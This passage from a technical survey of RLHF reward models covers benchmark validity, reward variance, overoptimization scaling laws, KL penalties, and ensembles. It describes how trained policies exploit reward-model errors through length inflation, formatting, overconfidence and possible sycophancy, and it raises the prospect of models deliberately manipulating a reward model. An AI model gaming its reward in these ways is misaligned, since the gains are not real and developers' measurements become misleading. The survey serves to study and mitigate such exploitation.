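The models scored lowest on precise instructions. Apart from the Skywork model, which had the best average, only two of the 21 leading models listed scored above 55 on these. One model based on Gemma 2 27B scored just 37.5, although Wu and colleagues described it as state of the art on the original RewardBench.

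One category tests the size of the score gaps as well as the ranking. Its questions have several correct answers; one example is "Name a color of the rainbow." Suppose a reward model gives red 2.0, green 1.7, blue 1.5 and the wrong answer, pink, 1.3. The ranking is correct, but the gap between blue and pink is 0.2, while the gap between red and blue is 0.5. The model loses credit for this because training on these scores would push a policy more strongly toward always answering "red" than away from answering "pink".

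A benchmark measures performance on unfamiliar text only as long as developers don't train on similar questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) develops its evaluation method on 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 categories and tests it on the remaining 1,263. This split fairly measures performance on new questions, but they are the same kind of questions as those used in development.

### Does a higher benchmark score produce a better policy?

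A reward model's benchmark score mostly predicts how well it performs in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. Accuracy on the benchmark's factual questions was the best single predictor, and accuracy on its mathematics questions predicted performance in mathematics and coding especially well.

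The link between benchmark scores and performance is much weaker for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies trained on them. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Their benchmark helped to identify poor reward models, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on it all produced policies that averaged about 60, as long as they suited the starting policy.

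A reward model's match with the policy mattered more than its benchmark score. When the reward model and policy came from different lineages, even some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, and changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't fix this. Results also dropped considerably when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model rather than simply download the highest-scoring one.

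### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin and colleagues offer one explanation for why accuracy predicts so little. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ across the answers that the current policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

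Here r̄(x) is the average reward for the policy's answers to the prompt. If the variance is close to zero, every answer gets about the same reward, so training changes the policy very little.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each 25% of the time, and their true qualities are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Reward model A ranks all four correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Reward model B puts the two worst answers in the wrong order but separates the good answers clearly.

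| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, from worst answer to best | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.10, 0.00, 0.60, 0.90 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.135 |
| Chance of the best answer after one step | 25.1% | 28.2% |
| Average true quality after one step | 2.503 | 2.595 |

The last two rows assume a learning rate of 1, no KL penalty and a separate adjustable weight for each answer. The gradient on an answer's weight is its probability times its score minus the average score, or 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375 for the best answer with model A and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 with model B. True quality starts at 2.5 and improves about 30 times as much with model B, the less accurate model.

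Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so making the variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. This holds for both the true reward and the learned one. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one, though this proof assumes a separate weight for every answer, as in the example.

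Multiplying model A's scores by 33 would work in this example, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by the group's standard deviation. But Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them, and they report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO. A reward model can use a wide range of scores overall and still give nearly the same score to everything a particular policy writes.

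In their main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a method that, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. They made one reward model by compressing the true scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. Training with any of the five ordinary reward models, whose variances ranged from 0.314 to 0.630, improved true quality faster. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward.

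After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true quality was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on the public pairs. A combination of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the one built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the ordinary reward models, true quality leveled off sooner and could fall. Accurate models typically reached a given quality with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

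Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several starting policies. The least accurate model had the highest variance for every policy, and it produced the largest gains in its own score but not in true quality. In best-of-n, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, because only their order determines which answer is selected. This fits the much stronger correlation that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-n.

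### What comes from the base model

Much of a reward model's ability to judge text comes from the language model it was built on. Qwen2.5 was already strong at mathematics, and in Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on its 7-billion-parameter version were better at mathematics than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, regardless of the preference data used. Two models fine-tuned differently from the same pretrained Llama also produced reward models with different strengths.

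Weaknesses may carry over too. Clymer and colleagues compared their reward models with a baseline that picks the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer. Their 30-billion-parameter reward model was right on 66% of the test pairs on average, but matched the baseline's choice on 70%. It tended to fail on the same examples as the baseline, and this overlap grew with model size.

It isn't clear why. Predictable answers were often the better ones in the training data, so the reward model may have learned to use predictability as a shortcut. But training on the data where this shortcut worked best did not produce many more of these shared mistakes. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up traits common in internet text, such as an agreeable manner, because the base model already represents them strongly, though they consider the evidence weak. A reward model trained on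 millions of varied pairs may also depend less on such traits than their 2023 models did.

### Training changes that improve transfer

Fine-tuning can also damage useful knowledge in the base model, because early gradients from the untrained scalar head can distort the hidden states learned in pretraining. Freezing the base model avoids this but leaves the reward model too weak. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* that training only a new head gave 63.8% accuracy on familiar data, compared with 72.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

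Their solution is to keep the language model's original output layer next to the scalar head and train both:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The second term rewards the language model for assigning a high probability to the preferred answer, so the shared hidden states must stay useful for writing text. This method needs only one reward model and no extra data. The table shows results for a 2-billion-parameter model and also includes the average or minimum over three reward models for comparison.

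| Training pairs and method | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000, standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000, three models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000, with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000, standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000, three models combined | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000, with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chat answers. Both differ from the training data, and the text loss helped more on them than on familiar data. It also helped more when there was less training data. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on RewardBench from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000 training pairs, and from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000. The team did not test models above 10 billion parameters.

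*HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the original output layer but trains it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. Across five datasets, this raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 74.1% for the small Phi-2 model and from 73.2% to 76.5% for a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Mistral model.

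The gains on unfamiliar data were less even. On other datasets about similar subjects, they averaged 1.6 points for Phi-2 and 2.3 for Mistral. On related parts of RewardBench, Mistral's average gain was 7.8 points, but this combines a gain of 32.8 points for one of the five training sets with an average of 1.6 for the other four. For Phi-2, the paper reports an average gain of 8.35, but that is the sum of the five gains, and their mean is 1.67. A model trained with DPO alone and used as a scorer fell to around chance or below on much of the unfamiliar data.

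The two methods differ mainly in the text loss, and the simpler loss may be safer. When Yang and colleagues used DPO as the text loss in their own method, with 40,000 pairs, the model scored 71.6 on HHH-Alignment, against 78.7 with the plain text loss. Choosing between similar answers remains difficult with either loss. The HAF-RM version of Mistral picked the same best answer out of eight as GPT-4 only 18.2% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the standard reward model and 12.5% for random choice.

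Wu and colleagues instead train a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. They add the squared difference between the two scores to the loss, multiplied by a constant. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, the changes in reWordBench lowered the standard model's accuracy from 70.6% to 54.1%, and the new model's from 66.4% to 57.7%. The new model's accuracy fell about half as much, but it was 4 points lower before the changes.

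Almost none of this improvement came from paraphrases. The drop on paraphrased versions of these questions went from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average drop on the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The method did not help with safety questions either. The standard model remained more accurate on them even after the changes, at 75.3% to 73.1%. The training data contained no dedicated safety examples. The new reward model did better than the standard one both for choosing the best of 64 answers and for fine-tuning a policy on the chosen answers, winning up to 59% of comparisons judged by another language model.

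## What happens when a language model is optimized against a reward model?

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives an early and clear example of overoptimization. The team trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. An annotator compared clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from the choices. In most experiments the annotator was a program that chose the clip with the higher game score, so the team knew exactly what the reward model should have learned. They kept adding comparisons of the agent's latest play, up to 6,800 in all.

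They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the reward model wrongly scored highly. When annotators kept providing new comparisons during training, they could mark such behavior down as soon as it became common. The team saw temporary drops in those runs, but saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

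### Why optimization finds the errors

A fixed test measures a reward model's errors on answers chosen in advance. Optimization selects answers that score well, including bad answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. If a reward model gave an absurdly high score to one bad answer in 1,000, its accuracy on a benchmark would fall by about 0.1 points, which nobody would notice. But best-of-16 would pick such an answer for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 for 63%. Reinforcement learning compounds the problem, because each update makes that kind of answer more common in the next batch.

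Ordinary noise in the scores also makes the highest-scoring answers look better than they are. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out the case where the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, only half of any gain in score reflects better quality, on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would then score about 4.6 points above average but be only about 2.3 points better, where a point is one standard deviation of true quality.

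This kind of noise can't explain the Atari collapse, because under it true quality still rises whenever the score does. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from text like the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than anyone wants.

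### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring this effect with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the results.

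They describe the results with two curves. R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

α describes how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it back down. Each method has its own values. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from the number of samples:

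$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve gives:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β, or 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and falls to zero at twice that distance, which takes about 200 billion. No developer will sample that many answers, so with these values best-of-n would mostly waste computation rather than ruin the output. Going from 16 samples to 1,400 adds only 0.26 to the gain.

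Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n can. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, again illustrative values, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and the gain falls to zero at d = 7.4, or 55 nats. Reinforcement learning also needed more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe number of nats for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. At equal proxy scores, the two methods were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak in true quality.

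Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 samples. The exact form of the reinforcement learning curve is less certain. It can't hold close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods such as DPO, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but that a simple quadratic in d fits about as well. The general pattern of a rise followed by a fall is better established. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this pattern has remained consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

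### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger proxies had the same α as smaller ones but a lower β, so quality rose at the same rate but started to fall later. Small changes in β have a large effect. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79. In best-of-n sampling, β also fell as proxy size increased.

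More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size remained close to chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training for four epochs instead of one did not improve it. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can gain more than

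$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the policy's allowed KL divergence from the reference model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. The first limit applies because a small divergence allows only mild selection among the reference model's answers. The second applies because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.001, the data limit is 6.4 nats, and moving further than that from the reference model can't raise the maximum gain. Doubling the limit to 12.8 nats would take about 600 times as many comparisons.

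Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy, using up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is in doubt for that model, though it improved the fit for the larger proxies. Overall, returns to data diminish steeply. The experiments used no human labels and did not train a policy, so it is still unclear how well the formula applies to a real run.

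Evidence is mixed on whether larger policies overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same amount of overoptimization, with performance peaking at nearly the same KL divergence. NVIDIA's engineers saw more overoptimization as their Nemotron policies grew. Gao and colleagues tested only two small policies, in 2022, so their result is weak evidence against NVIDIA's experience. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

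### Does a KL penalty help?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did no more than early stopping would. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, and the penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, with no matching gain in quality. Early stopping is still useful if a developer knows when to stop. The team cautioned that the penalty's effect might depend on their training settings.

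*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then behave like the reference model almost all the time and occasionally give an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores extremely high.

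Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one. Each row of the table describes a policy that gives answers with errors larger than t just often enough to raise its average score by at least about 10 points.

| Size of the error | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
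| Over 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can gain the extra points with almost no KL divergence from the reference model by relying on rarer and larger errors. Its other answers are ordinary, so it is hardly better than the reference model. If the errors are light-tailed, the same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

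Their tests on two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. One of them, Starling 7B, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have added only about 0.02 points to the average score, while adding 13 nats to the KL divergence. The heavy-tailed failure therefore looks like more of a risk for future reward models than for these two, and capping the reward would rule it out. The proof also shows only that such policies exist, and reinforcement learning may not find them.

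Light-tailed errors don't guarantee the good result either, because the errors must also be independent of quality. The falling curves in Gao and colleagues' simulations are a reason to doubt that the errors are independent. For example, an error that grows with answer length is not independent of quality if length also affects how good the answer is.

### Longer answers

Writing longer answers is the best-documented way that policies exploit reward models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a standard reward model's scores and answer length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward model doubled its average answer length on a set of difficult chat prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

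Developers can correct for length at several points. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the lengths in the training pairs and also splits the score during training:

$$r(x,y)=r_q(x,y)+\rho\cdot\mathrm{length}(y)$$

The second term accounts for the part of the preference that length explains, so that r_q can mainly measure quality. *CoLD* (2025) lists methods that work on a trained reward model. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score. Another estimates the typical score of answers of similar length and subtracts that. A third varies the correction with the prompt, since a detailed plan needs a longer answer than a date.

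The reported results are mixed. The correction in the 2025 paper on inductive bias did best among the methods it compared, but lowered the correlation only from 0.53 to 0.47. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction made one reward model's length bias worse on unfamiliar data, raising the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. The most encouraging results come from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which rescales the rewards within each GRPO group. With this method, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost exactly their original length, while its benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

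A length penalty can do harm even when it shortens answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points per 100 tokens from its reward. The table compares training without a penalty to training with the strongest one.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
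| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of higher confidence in a right answer than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model became more confident and less accurate on trivia, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy had stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly. They call this bias substitution, because the policy exploits a second bias once exploiting the first no longer raises its reward. The result comes from one policy and one reward model, and the strongest penalty was severe, taking 16 points off a 200-token answer. A milder penalty might have done less harm.

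### Formatting

The evidence on formatting is more limited, though the format swap in reWordBench showed how much it can influence a reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a case study in which a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. One of four answers provides it and scores 8. Another is wordy and repetitive, with bold type and buzzwords, and scores 20.

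Because of the inflated score, training on this group also makes the policy less likely to give the good answer, the one the user asked for. The four scores average 9, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66, close to the maximum of 1.73 for a group of four. Without the wordy answer, the average would have been 5.3 and the good answer's advantage would have been positive.

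### Noticing exploitation during a run

The reward model's own score doesn't help detect exploitation, because it rises whether the policy's answers are improving or only exploiting the reward model's errors. Retesting the reward model on a fixed benchmark doesn't help either, because the benchmark doesn't contain the policy's new answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that measurements on a fixed set of answers can't establish whether a bias correction will work after optimization. They construct four situations in which all such measurements are identical, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each answer. After optimization, the correction works in one situation and lowers true quality in another. Measuring the optimized policy's own answers distinguishes the situations, but only for biases that the developer has thought to measure. They also surveyed 30 published corrections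 and found none with enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias without shifting the policy to another.

They recommend tracking at least length, confidence, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and correctness on the policy's own outputs. Length is the easiest to track because it only requires counting tokens at each checkpoint. A rise in length doesn't prove exploitation, though. With the reward rescaling that kept Qwen3-8B's answers short, length rose and then fell during training. Tracking length alone can also miss changes in sycophancy. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had behaved badly, the answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A policy rewarded for brevity might therefore become more sycophantic, although Lamparth and colleagues did not see this in their own training run.

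A second reward model that isn't used in training can serve as another check. Its score takes the place of the gold model's score in the simulations, and a widening gap between it and the training score is a warning sign. This method looks more reliable in the simulations than in practice because the gold model is correct by definition. A real second model may share the first one's errors, especially if both were trained from the same base model, and both scores would then rise together without a widening gap to reveal the problem. If the second model is clearly better, the developer has good reason to train on it instead, unless running it at every step takes too much compute.

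Fresh human labels avoid the errors that reward models share. People compare the policy's latest answers with those from an earlier checkpoint, and a falling win rate alongside a rising reward-model score indicates overoptimization. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a small decline is easy to miss. People can also prefer an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues point out that their simulations leave out this kind of error, because they treat the gold model's scores as correct.

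### Retraining on the policy's new answers

The new human labels can also be used to train the reward model. In the Atari experiments, adding comparisons of the agent's latest play prevented the lasting exploitation that occurred with frozen reward models. Razin and colleagues' results support this for language models, since reward models ranked the policy's answers better when the training pairs included answers from that policy.

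Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to predict the benefit. If a developer divides a run of total distance d into k equal parts and retrains the reward model before each new part, the final gain becomes

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, one round gives a gain of 1.36, two rounds give 2.30 and four give 3.24. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from seven rounds to eight adds only 0.18. The prediction assumes that retraining leaves α and β unchanged and that the distances add up. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and under its assumptions retraining doesn't reduce the ordinary noise that lowers α.

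*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a simulated gold model. Overoptimization decreased with each round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Developers can combine retraining with an ensemble, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends, though Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that ensembles do not prevent.

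Developers must also choose which policy to start from each time they retrain the reward model. In the 2025 experiments, returning to the original policy every time was the most robust choice, though it made optimization somewhat less flexible. A policy carried over from the previous round keeps any exploits it has learned, and training against the new reward model then has to remove them.

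## Does combining several reward models prevent exploitation?

A policy exploits a reward model by producing answers that the model wrongly scores highly. An ensemble relies on several reward models making different mistakes, so that an answer that one overrates should get lower scores from the others. Each of these models, called members, scores every answer, and a fixed rule combines their scores into one. Developers use the combined score in best-of-n or reinforcement learning like any other reward.

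An ensemble of five full-sized reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of a single one. Its members also need to make different mistakes, which is hard to achieve when they all start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs.

### How the members differ

The easiest way to make ensemble members differ is to fine-tune each one with a different random seed. The seed sets the initial weights of the scalar head and the order of the training pairs. All members share the same preference data and pretrained network.

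Developers can also train each ensemble member on its own sample of the preference data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly weighted each pair 2 or 0, separately for each member, so every member learned from about half of the pairs. But a model trained on less data is usually worse.

Of the ways to build an ensemble, pretraining a separate language model for each member takes the most compute. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a family of language models from Google, each with a different seed. The seed changed both the copy's initial weights and the sample of text it learned from. Members with different pretraining seeds therefore share an architecture and a source of text but learned their internal representations separately.

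### How to combine five scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the members' scores. The median and the minimum are less sensitive to one inflated score. Another approach subtracts a penalty from the mean when the members disagree:

$$r_{\text{ens}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here k is the number of members, r̄ is their mean score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the variance of their scores. Some developers subtract the standard deviation instead.

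Suppose five members score three answers to the same prompt:

- Answer A is good and scores 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0.
- Answer B is worse, but one member has a flaw that B exploits. It scores 6.0, 1.5, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5.
- Answer C is bad, but all five members have the same flaw. It scores 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
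| Minimum | 1.90 | 1.40 | 3.90 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 0.78 | 4.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.94 | 0.60 | 3.94 |

The mean ranks B above A because of a single inflated score, but the other four rules rank A above B. Every rule ranks C first because the members give it nearly identical scores.

The variance penalty ranks A above B here only if λ is above about 0.12. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which uses five-member ensembles as a baseline, chooses λ from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and of these only 0.5 is large enough. The right value also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

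Most of these rules also require each member's scores to be centered, so that they don't include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose the flawed member's constant is −10, so that it gives A −8.0 and B −4.0. It still prefers B by 4 points, but the minimum is now −8.0 for A and −4.0 for B, so the ensemble follows the one flawed member and selects B. The variance penalty also selects B, with −8.0 for A and −2.0 for B. The median still works in this example, but if all five members have widely spaced constants, it returns the score of whichever member has the middle constant. Only the mean always ranks the answers as it would without the constants, because a constant shifts it equally for every answer to the prompt.

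Additive constants don't explain all the disagreement between reward models. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compared ten independently trained reward models and found that the median variance of their scores for preferred answers was above 3.81 on every dataset. The models also disagreed about the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, which doesn't change when a constant is added to both.

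### A simulation with noisy labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The team trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble combined five proxies fine-tuned with different random seeds.

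In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models ended with gold scores about 30% higher than single proxies with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. (The abstract gives the larger figure as "up to 70%".) Combining the ensemble's scores by taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty showed no overoptimization. Taking the mean led to overoptimization with noisy labels, but still ended well ahead of single proxies.

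The percentages exaggerate the improvement because they depend on the gold model's arbitrary zero point. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt avoids this. With noisy labels, the ensemble's chosen answer had a higher gold score than a single proxy's on about 58% of prompts. With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the ensembles' answers scored higher on 72% to 74% of prompts, so the benefit didn't disappear as the reward models grew.

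In PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up considerably worse because it couldn't move as far from its starting point. Quality remained stable in one ensemble experiment that ran for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000.

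Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members' scores for the policy's answers varied. With noisy labels, the variance rose to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on the mean score, but only to about 1.2 times with a variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently pushed the policy towards answers like B, which one or two members score too highly. Ensembles of four members worked about as well as ensembles of five, while ensembles of three were noticeably worse.

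The sample answers show a limit of the ensembles that the gold score doesn't reflect. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty avoided this repetition, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city, when it is about 14 miles away. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters may not have learned the distance, but training with the ensemble didn't make it omit the number.

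*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit from using the minimum of three scores in another simulation with different language models. The paper mainly aimed to build an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources because its members share most of one network.

### Does disagreement reveal mistakes?

The conservative rules assume that ensemble members disagree about the answers they score wrongly. Gleave and Irving tested this assumption in 2022 and got discouraging results. They started from a language model with 417 million parameters and trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries. The members differed in the initial weights of the final layer and in their samples of the training data.

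The first test was active learning, a method for reducing labeling costs by choosing the most informative pairs. The program repeatedly drew 16 unlabeled pairs and requested a label for the pair the ensemble members disagreed on most, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

This could have happened even if disagreement were a good measure of error, for example if all pairs were about equally informative. So Gleave and Irving also trained ensembles on labels from another reward model, whose exact preference probabilities they knew, and compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ordered the pairs perfectly by error. It increased only modestly with more members or a larger language model. The ensemble's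 average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement gave little indication of which individual predictions were wrong.

An ensemble could still help during optimization, even if the correlation is weak on ordinary summaries. Optimization pushes a policy toward extreme scores, and a single extreme score, like the 6.0 for answer B, produces a lot of disagreement. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several smaller models instead.

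### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this idea with T5 models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They pretrained five models at each size and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that are consistent with their source. They trained the reward models for the first two tasks on human preference pairs, and those for the third on labels of single texts.

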